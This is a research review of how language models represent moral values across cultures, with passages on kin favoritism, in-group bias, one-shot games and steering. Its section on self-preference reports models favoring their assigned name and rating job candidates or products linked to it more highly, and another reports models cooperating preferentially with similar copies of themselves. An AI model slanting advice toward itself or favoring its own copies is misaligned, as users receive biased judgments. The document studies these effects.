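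The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among individual values, they tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and underestimate equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones.

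The researchers call this stereotyping, because people also tend to overrate the virtues of groups like their own and underrate those of others. But if Nigerians and Moroccans give higher ratings than Canadians, a model that gave all three countries the same middling rating would also overrate Canadians and underrate the other two. The direction of the errors therefore can't show whether the model has a distorted picture of each country or doesn't distinguish between them at all.

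In a replication, 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries answered in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the researchers prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so the English prompts do not explain the earlier result.

Another test used a questionnaire on the seven cooperative behaviors that Curry and colleagues looked for in ethnographies, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The models' estimates were again far off for non-Western populations. These errors matter because the seven behaviors are among the best candidates for universal moral values. A model can correctly predict that people everywhere approve of helping family but badly misjudge how strongly they feel about it.

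The main results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024, with similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. These results may not hold for current models. The researchers collected the main human sample online, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people. Moral questionnaires also don't always work well across cultures. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, answers to an older version of this questionnaire did not fit its five intended values in a study of 27 countries, although the six-value version did better in 19.

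### Changing the language

A model learns a language from texts written by its speakers, so it might also pick up their values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They asked it 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, each about whether an action can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the same languages as the surveys but named no country, so the answers were the model's own. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

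The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not follow language families and did not reliably bring the answers closer to the speakers' values. Agreement with the surveys was highest for English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also placed Western and non-Western countries closer together in their values than they really are, while distances within each group mostly stayed the same or grew slightly.

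The method explains part of this. Kenyan interviewers used English 86% of the time, so Kenya's score consists mostly of the model's English answers and has to resemble Britain's. Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia, where all the interviews were in Arabic, get identical scores. But the method can't explain all of it, because many countries in the sample, such as Japan and Thailand, don't share their language with any other country.

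The results also depended heavily on the subject.

| Questions | People's answers | GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares, claiming undue benefits | Mostly disapproving, but less than the model | Near-total condemnation in almost every country |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Large differences, with Western countries more accepting | Clustered in the Western range |
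| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Large differences inside both groups | Western and non-Western scores overlap, as in the surveys |
| Political violence | Low acceptance everywhere | Scattered, with many scores near the middle |

The second group of questions accounts for most of the shrinkage. (One sentence in the paper describes the model as stricter on these matters than non-Western populations, which is hard to square with the rest of the analysis.)

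GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but Wedgwood and colleagues got a similar result for language with newer and larger ones. Switching language without naming a country changed the fit by between −0.034 and +0.012 in their four models, and the fit got worse in three of them.

### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

Most surveys cover countries, and even the least Western countries have newspapers, schools and a large presence online. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) studied six small-scale societies about which there is much less text. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) For each society, software searched the web and had a model condense the results into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then received the profile, was told to answer as a representative member of the society, and played the dictator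 and ultimatum games for a day's wage. It said yes or no 100 times to each possible division, from 0% to 100% of the sum in steps of 10%.

Although these are games, the exercise is closer to a survey because the model is in effect predicting what a Hadza or Aché person would do. Anthropologists have run the same games with real members of most of these societies.

| Society | Ultimatum game: offers rejected in the field | Ultimatum game: agent's rejections of 10–30% offers | Dictator game: average gift in the field | Dictator game: how often the agent agreed to give nothing |
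|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 24%; 43% of offers up to a fifth | 77% | 20–30% | 7% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 5%; 10% of offers up to a fifth | 54% | No data | 20% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 0% | 68% | 41% | 21% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 0% | 73% | No data | 3% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 4% | 72% | 40–50% | 11% |
| Yanomami (Brazil and Venezuela) | No data | 91% | No data | 1% |

The ultimatum comparison is rough because people in the field responded only to the offers they received. But the most common Tsimané offer was 25%, and nobody turned one down, while the synthetic Tsimané rejected most offers of that size.

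Like people in the field experiments, the agents generally accepted larger offers more often. The synthetic Aché accepted 13% of the time when offered a tenth of the money, 40% when offered three tenths and 61% when offered half, and the others showed a similar rise with a few small dips. This pattern is the best-known fact about the game, so GPT-3.5 could have produced it without any profile.

The profiles should have added the difference in levels, but they mostly failed to. Without a profile, GPT-3.5 rejected almost every offer up to half. With one, it rejected fewer, but still far more than real members of these societies do, probably because the profiles shifted the model too little from its default. The Hadza agent rejected more low offers than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, as in the field, and González Bonorino and colleagues count this as a qualitative match. They suggest that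 the high rejection rates might reflect these societies' growing contact with markets, but they have no field data showing such a change.

The dictator game results were worse. Real Tsimané give more than real Hadza, but the synthetic Tsimané agreed to give nothing three times as often as the synthetic Hadza. It is unclear whether this difference means anything, because the agents refused nearly every division. The synthetic Aché never agreed to an even split in 100 tries. The synthetic Yanomami agreed to 4 proposals out of 1,100. The researchers describe this as close to pure self-interest, but a purely selfish player would agree to give nothing, and this agent did so only once in 100 tries. The model may have misinterpreted the prompt, which asked whether it accepted giving "at most" a certain amount.

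González Bonorino and colleagues propose using their agents to pilot experiments and suggest hypotheses, not to replace fieldwork. They also note that Western authors wrote most of the profiles' sources, which included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. A model working from such a profile can at best predict how outsiders would describe the society.

### Telling a shared value from a Western default

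A model may give the same answer for every country because it reproduces a human universal, or because it gives a single default answer regardless of country, formed by mostly Western text and by post-training. A high correlation with survey data does not rule out the second explanation.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to rate, from −1 to 1, how acceptable various behaviors are in different countries, and compared the ratings with the World Values Survey. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. But this figure pools 1,045 combinations of country and behavior, and people everywhere condemn some behaviors more than others. In the following invented example, the model does not distinguish between the two countries.

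| Topic and country | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing, country A | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stealing, country B | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Divorce, country A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Divorce, country B | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92. The models in the study very likely contain more information about countries than this one does, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much more. Their correlations averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, as we would expect if they relied on a Western default.

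A better test takes one question at a time and uses questions on which countries are known to differ. A question about stealing can't distinguish a shared human value from a Western default, because both lead to the same answer, but a question about divorce can. Suppose acceptance of divorce averages 7 out of 10 in Western countries and 4 elsewhere. A model that answers 7 for every country is repeating the Western average. A model that answers 5 for every country has blended the two averages, and its answer isn't a universal either, because it may not describe anyone.

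The useful questions about moral values concern authority, loyalty and purity, because people's answers to these differed most between the 19 cultural settings in Münker's (2025) *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*. Münker had open models answer a moral questionnaire 50 times for each setting and checked whether their answers varied more between settings than between repetitions for the same setting. Mistral 7B's answers differed reliably between settings on only 2 of the 36 statements, while Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34. Qwen's answers were also the closest to the human ones overall, and Mistral's were the furthest away. A model that gives the same answers for every setting can't be right about questions on which the settings differ, though a model whose answers vary could still vary in the wrong direction.

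The test also needs control questions on which people agree. GPT-4o-mini's answers converge on abortion and divorce, where populations disagree widely, but vary on political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject. Agreement among its answers is therefore poor evidence that people agree.

For conditional universals, a model should show the same directional effect in every society but at different levels, so identical answers everywhere would count against it. The synthetic agents reproduced the effect of larger offers, but all of them rejected more than half of low offers, while real rejection rates for such offers ranged from 0% to 43%.

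Newer models do considerably better when the prompt names the country and asks for a prediction. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had four models estimate the spread of answers to ten World Values Survey questions in 40 countries. They placed the results on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

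The researchers also divided the spread of each model's country positions by the spread in the survey. A ratio below 1 means the model flattens the differences between countries. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no significant flattening on either axis. Claude Opus 4.8 showed significant flattening on both, with ratios of 0.65 for traditional versus secular values and 0.88 for self-expression. Qwen3.6-Plus also showed significant flattening on self-expression, with a ratio of 0.77.

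It isn't clear how much of the improvement over GPT-4o-mini comes from the models and how much from the way the question was asked. Daryani and colleagues named the country and asked for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, while Vicario and colleagues asked for a single number. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that asking for proportions and standard deviations recovers the range of human answers better than common methods, so the question format may cause some of the flattening in other studies.

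Even these results show some signs of a default. Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately are in East and Southeast Asia. The models also tracked change poorly. Nearly all the countries moved toward secular and self-expressive values over the survey period, and the models reproduced that general direction, but only Gemini's answers consistently reflected when individual countries had changed. All four models also overstated the change in the four countries whose values had barely shifted. The models may be reproducing a general pattern of modernization even for places where it didn't happen, though four countries are too few to be sure.

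## Dilemmas and preference tests: kin, friends and one's own group

A dilemma forces a model to choose between family loyalty and obeying the law, whereas in a survey it can approve of both. Researchers can also change who is involved in the dilemma while keeping everything else the same, to test for kin favoritism (giving relatives more help, leniency or resources than non-relatives).

### Reporting a relative

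The burglary case comes from a larger whistleblowing experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each type of crime has four levels of severity. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst puts the victim in the hospital with fractures.

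Each combination of closeness and severity appeared in 27 versions, and each version came with three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? This made 1,296 prompts. Six models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B) answered yes or no and gave a reason.

| Question | How often the models said yes | Effect of a closer culprit |
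|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Median above 90% in every model | Slightly less reporting |
| Do people report it? | About 50% on average | Much less reporting |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% on average | Slightly less reporting |

In all six models and for all three questions, reporting became less common the closer the culprit was. Studies of human witnesses have found an effect in the same direction. But the models' kin favoritism was large only when they predicted what other people would do. Closeness had little effect on their own decisions or their judgments of what is right.

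The gap may be partly an artifact of the test. With reporting rates above 90%, closeness has little room to make a difference, and nearly everyone agrees that a witness should report a serious beating. The wording is also ambiguous, because the scenario describes "someone" who sees "their sibling" commit a crime, but the question asks whether "you" report it. A model could reasonably answer as a bystander unrelated to anyone in the story.

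People might show some of the same gap. They tend to think they behave better than average, so many would probably say that others protect a guilty brother but that they would not. The study doesn't have human answers to all three questions, so we can't tell how much of the models' gap is unusual.

It does have a small human check, in which four annotators judged 80 of the cases. All four agreed on 61% of them. The models ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the annotators (the rank correlation averaged 0.94), but their forecasts differed from the annotators' judgments by about 25 percentage points on average. The annotators judged whether someone *should* report each case, while the models predicted whether people *do*. The similar ordering could also come mostly from severity, since anyone would rank a beating above a shove. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether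 the models predict the right amount of leniency toward relatives.

The models' reasons fit the same split. In one case, a witness's best friend has broken into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini judged that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. Across the models, loyalty-related words made up a larger share of the reasons when the culprit was closer to the witness, and this increase was largest for forecasts. The word list counts "family" and "companion" as loyalty words, so part of the increase may come from models naming the relationship. That can't explain why the increase was largest for forecasts, though, because the relationships were the same for all three questions. A classifier that scores whole passages gave a similar pattern.

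In some models, choices differ more from judgments. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, with different sizes and post-training. One version predicted that people would report 75% of the time but chose to report only 60% of the time, which reverses the usual gap. Two others judged reporting to be right in 77% and 84% of cases but chose it in only 61% and 53%, and predicted that people would almost never report.

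DeepSeek-V3.1's result for its own decisions is also less certain than the rest, because the model gave a usable answer to that question only 82% of the time, compared with over 99% for the other five models. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but DeepSeek gave almost no unusable answers to the other two questions.

### Breaking a rule for someone close

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which neither option is obviously right, which leaves more room for a relationship to affect the answer. They also addressed the model as "you", which makes it clear that the relationship is the model's own.

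In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of people, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version replaces the group with "your family". Another version adds that killing the leader could prevent more deaths and crimes, and a third adds an emotional detail, the hostages' terrified screams. Every version offers the same two options, killing the leader or refusing to.

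The full set, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 original dilemmas, plus 269 variations that spell out consequences, 138 emotional ones and 178 relational ones. GPT-4o wrote the variations and the researchers reviewed them. Each of 22 models answered each version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options, to average out the effects of format and order.

The researchers then measured how much each variation changed the probability of breaking the rule:

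$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{new version}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original}).$$

If a model chooses to kill the gang leader 20% of the time to save strangers and 26% of the time to save its family, its shift is 0.06. As a human comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of any dilemma.

| What the new version adds | Shift in people (20 dilemmas) | Average shift in 22 models (108 dilemmas) |
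|---|---|---|
| Spelled-out consequences | 0.083 | about 0.10 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | about 0.06 |
| A close relationship | 0.122 | about 0.05 |

People's answers shifted most when the person affected was close to them, whereas most models' answers shifted most when the prompt spelled out the consequences. The models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but less than half as much.

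The human ranking is fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.05 to 0.19 for the relational shift and 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, so the true order could be different. The participants were also mostly young Europeans who were told to go with their gut feeling, which probably favors family over calculation. It is safer to conclude that a close relationship influences both people and models, and probably influences people more.

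"Close" could mean a brother, a best friend or an entire family, so the experiment can't show whether a sibling counts for more than a cousin, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

Larger models came closer to the human figure. The relational shift averaged 0.031 in open models with under 10 billion parameters, 0.083 in those with 10 to 100 billion, and 0.107 in those with more than 100 billion. But the two larger size groups have only two models each, and both models in the largest group are versions of DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose size is not public, shifted by only 0.047, and by 0.033 when it reasoned before answering.

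An average shift also doesn't show whether the same dilemmas move people and models. Sauter and Schirmer checked this by correlating the two sets of shifts across the 20 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that the dilemmas have the same order for both, and 0 would mean no relation. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Close relationship | Vivid suffering | Consequences |
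|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.24 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

For close relationships, the correlation was positive in 18 of the 22 models but averaged only 0.18. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only Qwen2-7B's did. One such result among 22 models could easily be due to chance.

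Noise in the human data limits how high these correlations could go. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would typically move the human shift for a single dilemma by around 0.12, as large as the average effect. We therefore can't tell from the low correlations whether models favor close others in the same situations as people do.

In the individual dilemmas, people's answers shifted a lot when the relationship made them responsible for someone's care, as when breaking the law would help a parent rather than a stranger, while many models' answers shifted less or inconsistently. When the scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, people's answers still shifted but the models' hardly changed.

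### Turning the effect up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also changed the relational effect from inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, for the original and relational versions of 106 dilemmas. For each dilemma, they subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then averaged the directions, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the relationship had made the model more willing to break the rule.

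They then tested the resulting direction $s$ on 32 new dilemmas by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha s.$$

Positive values of $\alpha$ should strengthen the effect of a close relationship, and negative values should weaken it. Each additional unit of $\alpha$ raised the shift by about 0.017. According to the fitted line, the shift is 0.058 without steering, about 0.14 at $\alpha = 5$ and slightly below zero at $\alpha = -5$. Steering lowered the model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by one to three percentage points.

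So developers could in principle give this model more or less of the disposition without retraining it. It is less clear that the direction represents kinship. Adding it to the original dilemmas also made the model more willing to break rules, even though those dilemmas involved nobody close to the model. Since the averaging favored cases where the model moved toward breaking a rule, the direction may partly represent a general willingness to break rules.

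### Impartial principles and numerical relatives

Older models often endorsed impartiality as a general principle. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from 2023 and 2024 a questionnaire on utilitarianism, the view that we should do the most good for everyone, whoever they are. One part measures "impartial beneficence" on a scale from 1 to 7, with questions such as whether it is wrong to keep money you don't need if a donation would greatly help others.

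Ordinary people average 3.65 on this part. Ten of the 14 models that gave consistent answers scored significantly higher, including Google's small Gemma 1.1 7B at 6.14. But GPT-4 scored 3.64, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than people, at 3.13 and 3.15. So mainly the smaller models showed strong impartiality. The donation question measures generosity as much as impartiality, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model would treat a brother and a stranger equally.

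Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, tested kin favoritism without the usual family words. GPT-4o-mini controlled a population of agents on a grid, where they gathered sugar to stay alive and could attack their neighbors. The winner of a fight killed the loser and took its sugar. Each agent had a "gene", a number from −1 to 1 that its offspring inherited with small changes. According to the agents' prompt, a greater difference between two agents' genes made aggression more likely.

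The agents mostly ignored this. Differences between genes explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. Agents attacked more readily when they had more sugar than their neighbor, even though they couldn't see how much the neighbor had.

One explanation is that kin favoritism in models depends on familiar language about families, which would make it shallow. A gene value of 0.3 has none of the associations of "your brother". But the test may be too strict, since most people wouldn't feel much loyalty to a stranger with a similar number either. The agents also had more urgent problems, such as starvation. A larger model might have behaved differently.

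### "We are" and "they are"

People can favor their own group even when its members aren't related. Psychologists have produced this favoritism in experiments with groups as arbitrary as those who prefer Klee's paintings and those who prefer Kandinsky's. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the base models, and some of the post-trained ones, wrote more favorably about "we" and more negatively about "they".

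An earlier version of the study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), gives results for 56 models. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In web text written by people, the figures were 68% and 69%. Most models did not differ significantly from the human average on either measure.

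Training changed the effect a great deal. In three pairs of model families that differed mainly in instruction tuning (post-training to follow instructions), the tuned models were less negative about "they" but not significantly less positive about "we". Hu and colleagues also trained several older models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, "We are" raised the odds of a positive sentence by 86%, and "They are" raised the odds of a negative sentence by 82%. Afterward, "We are" raised the odds of a positive sentence by 361%, and "They are" raised the odds of a negative one by 550%.

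They then repeated this training on a small GPT-2 model with filtered tweets. When they removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences, the biases dropped to about the level of the original model or below. The strength of the in-group effect seems to depend directly on how often such bias appears in the training text.

The models in these results reproduce a human pattern in text, but that doesn't show that they are loyal to any group. One model described "we" as talented young people on their way up, as a company's website might. Organizations write many of the web's "we" sentences about themselves, so a model that predicts such text accurately will write positively about "we" whether or not it favors any group.

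*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) also found differences between in-groups and out-groups in Chinese-language models. Instruction tuning often reduced the difference in sentiment, but differences in toxic language were more persistent.

### Models that prefer themselves

A clearer test is to name the group and tell the model whether it belongs. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good words such as "love" and "joy" and bad words such as "hate" and "failure". For each word, the model had to pick either its own name or a competitor's. In the public chat apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made between 87% and 98% of their choices in their own favor.

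When the researchers used GPT-4o through the programming interface for developers, the preference disappeared. It favored GPT in 51% to 53% of its choices, about the rate expected by chance. This is probably because the chat app includes hidden instructions that give the model's name, and the programming interface leaves those instructions out. Without them, GPT-4o misidentified itself as Claude 2.0 when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was.

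This made a useful experiment possible, because the researchers could now choose the model's identity with one line of text.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Choices favoring GPT over Gemini | Choices favoring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference followed the name the model was given, regardless of which model it actually was. It appeared even with an invented model called Kingo. It also extended to the companies behind the models and, more weakly, to their chief executives.

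The assigned identity also affected advice on decisions. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another, a security product that used one of the models, and a medical chatbot built on one. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings significantly favored the option connected with the assigned identity. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o gave 5.17 points to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When assigned the Gemini identity, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher. The differences were usually under 0.3 points, so the bias was much weaker in realistic decisions than in the word task.

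This effect is robust in that it carries over from word lists to job candidates, though the tests covered only a few models from 2024 and 2025. It resembles human in-group favoritism more than kin favoritism. GPT-4o dropped its own name as soon as a prompt gave it another, and a new name doesn't change who someone's biological relatives are. People in the Klee and Kandinsky experiments also favored a group that an experimenter had just assigned to them.

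Another possible explanation, less psychological, is that telling the model at the start of a prompt that it is ChatGPT leads it to imitate a company's promotional writing, which generally praises the product. The experiments establish that the assigned identity causes the preference, but they can't distinguish a preference for oneself from a good imitation of such writing.

### Cooperating with a copy

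Two instances of the same language model are more alike than any human siblings, so we might expect a model that favors its own kind to help its copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Before each model chose, the researchers told it how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

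When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and went back to defecting at higher scores, but its cooperation rose steadily when the prompt said the score came from a test.

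This looks like kin favoritism, and the mathematics is surprisingly close to it. Suppose that cooperating costs a player $C$ and gives the other player $B$. If both cooperate, each earns $B - C$. Now suppose that one player considers defecting, and that the other would make the same switch with probability $b$. The player who defects can then expect

$$b \cdot 0 + (1-b)B = (1-b)B.$$

Cooperation is at least as good when $B - C \geq (1-b)B$, which simplifies to

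$$bB \geq C.$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. If a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, the threshold for cooperating is a similarity of one half, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues calculate for their game. The models generally needed somewhat more similarity than that to cooperate.

But the two formulas give a player different reasons to help. Hamilton's rule counts the relative's gain in itself, while the formula for similar players counts only the player's own gain. A player's choice is evidence about what a similar player will do, so a player that cooperates is more likely to get the better outcome for itself. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". It is controversial because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

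The models' written reasoning mostly fits the self-interested explanation. When another model classified the reasons they gave, getting the best result for themselves was important for every model. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for both players' total payoff was mostly absent. Written reasoning does not always reliably show what determines a model's choice, but Kundu and colleagues also cite a separate study in which cooperation depended on whether the models expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model.

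Some of the behavior fits neither explanation. The researchers told models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how the other player will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded as if the scores were meaningful, so the word "similarity" and a high number seem to be enough to make them cooperate. People make a similar mistake, since they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

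A dictator game would separate these explanations better, because the recipient makes no decision. Kin favoritism would still lead a model to give more to a close copy than to a dissimilar model. A self-interested model would have no reason to give anything, unless it thought the copy was dividing money in another game at the same time. Until a test like this shows otherwise, the cooperation is better evidence of strategic reasoning than of kin favoritism.

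### Whether an assistant should have favorites

One could object that this treats impartiality as a defect when we should want it. An assistant that serves millions of people shouldn't excuse a burglary because the burglar is somebody's brother. Sauter and Schirmer make a similar point about institutions, where fairness requires treating identical cases identically, and they warn that steering models toward human-like responses could copy human bias in favor of insiders. Developers may well instill some of this impartiality on purpose during post-training.

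The objection is a good reason not to train kin favoritism into assistants, but it doesn't change what the tests measure. If training has stopped a model from favoring relatives, its choices don't reproduce that human disposition, even if this makes it a better assistant. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the use. Someone simulating how witnesses behave needs the leniency people show relatives, and would do better to ask the model to predict what a witness would do than to ask it to act as the witness.

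The evidence also doesn't fit a general policy of impartiality very well. Most of the 22 models were more willing to break rules for someone close, if only by a few percentage points. An impartial assistant also wouldn't rate job candidates higher for praising it, as some models did. The models may have learned to be impartial in familiar moral situations, such as reporting a crime, but not in general.

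An assistant's impartiality can also go wrong when the relatives are the user's. A good adviser has no stake in whether a woman's brother goes to prison, but recognizes that she does. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* argues that consistently giving little weight to loyalty is "culturally selective", because many traditions, particularly in parts of East and South Asia, regard duties to family as part of morality rather than as a temptation to ignore it. Confucius, for example, held that a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep. The whistleblower study covered what is right, what people do and what the model would do, but not what the model would tell a user whose relative committed the crime. A direct test would have a user ask for advice about the same burglary twice, once when the burglar is her brother and once when he is a stranger.

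## One-shot games: fairness and costly punishment

Strangers who play a game once have no relatives to protect and no later rounds to prepare for, so self-interest doesn't explain why one would turn down money because the split is unfair, or pay to punish someone who shortchanged a third person. In every population that Henrich and colleagues tested, people did both, and more often as the division got worse, though the levels varied widely. A model that reproduces this disposition should therefore reject and punish more often as the division becomes more unfair.

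### How much unfairness a responder should tolerate

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for a dislike of unequal outcomes. If a player receives $x_i$ and the other player receives $x_j$, the first player values the result at

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

The envy weight $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other person, and the guilt weight $\beta$ measures how much the player dislikes having more.

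Suppose that a responder in the ultimatum game has an envy weight of 0.8 and receives an offer of $s$ out of 100, where $s$ is less than half. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. Accepting leaves the proposer ahead by $100 - 2s$, so it is worth

$$s - 0.8(100 - 2s) = 2.6s - 80.$$

This is positive only if $s$ exceeds 30.8, so the responder rejects 30 and accepts 31. For other envy weights $\alpha$, the cutoff is $100\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical human range, which puts the cutoff between 27 and 33.

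| Offer out of 100 | Value of accepting if $\alpha = 0.8$ | Envy weight above which a responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −54 | 0.125 |
| 20 | −28 | 0.33 |
| 30 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 24 | 2 |
| 49 | 47.4 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 50 | None is high enough |

A single responder with a fixed envy weight rejects every offer below a cutoff and accepts every offer above it. The curve in human data can be smooth because people have different weights, or because they choose less consistently when accepting and rejecting are worth about the same to them. Either way, a graded dislike of unfairness predicts that rejections decline across the whole range of low offers and become rare well before an even split.

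So the offer at which a model's rejections drop is more informative than the suddenness of the drop, which is not inhuman in itself. Rejecting an offer of 49 requires an envy weight about 30 times the typical human one. A model that rejects 49 as readily as 10 is better described by an all-or-nothing rule, such as "reject anything unequal", than by a strong dislike of inequality.

When the guilt weight is below 1, the formula never predicts that people will reject offers above half, but the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea do reject such offers.

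### Punishing on someone else's behalf

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a game where the punisher is only an observer. Two players have jointly earned 30 points, and the first divides them, keeping 15 to 20. The observer has 10 points and can cut the first player's earnings to zero for a price of 0 to 9 points. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of six divisions and ten prices, with a new pair of players each time. Participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before and after each choice.

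The human participants were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with an average age of about 24. The models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it one human participant's age, gender and personality scores.

People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped between the even split and 16:14, the smallest inequality in the experiment, and then stayed about level up to 20:10. The price influenced the models less than people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

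The models also punished more often than people overall. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, odds 11.7 times as high would mean punishing 83% of the time. The odds ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3 doesn't match its coefficient, which would imply odds about 90 million times the human ones. A coefficient that large usually means the model gave nearly the same answer every time, so the ratio wouldn't be very meaningful anyway.

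The models behaved as if they followed a rule that equal splits are fine and unequal ones deserve punishment, and Liu and colleagues interpret the results the same way. Envy can't explain the jump in punishment at 16:14, because the first player has more points than the observer even after an equal split, so an envious observer would have a reason to punish equal splits too. Like people, the models punish unfair divisions more than fair ones, but their punishment increases much less than people's as a division goes from slightly to very unfair.

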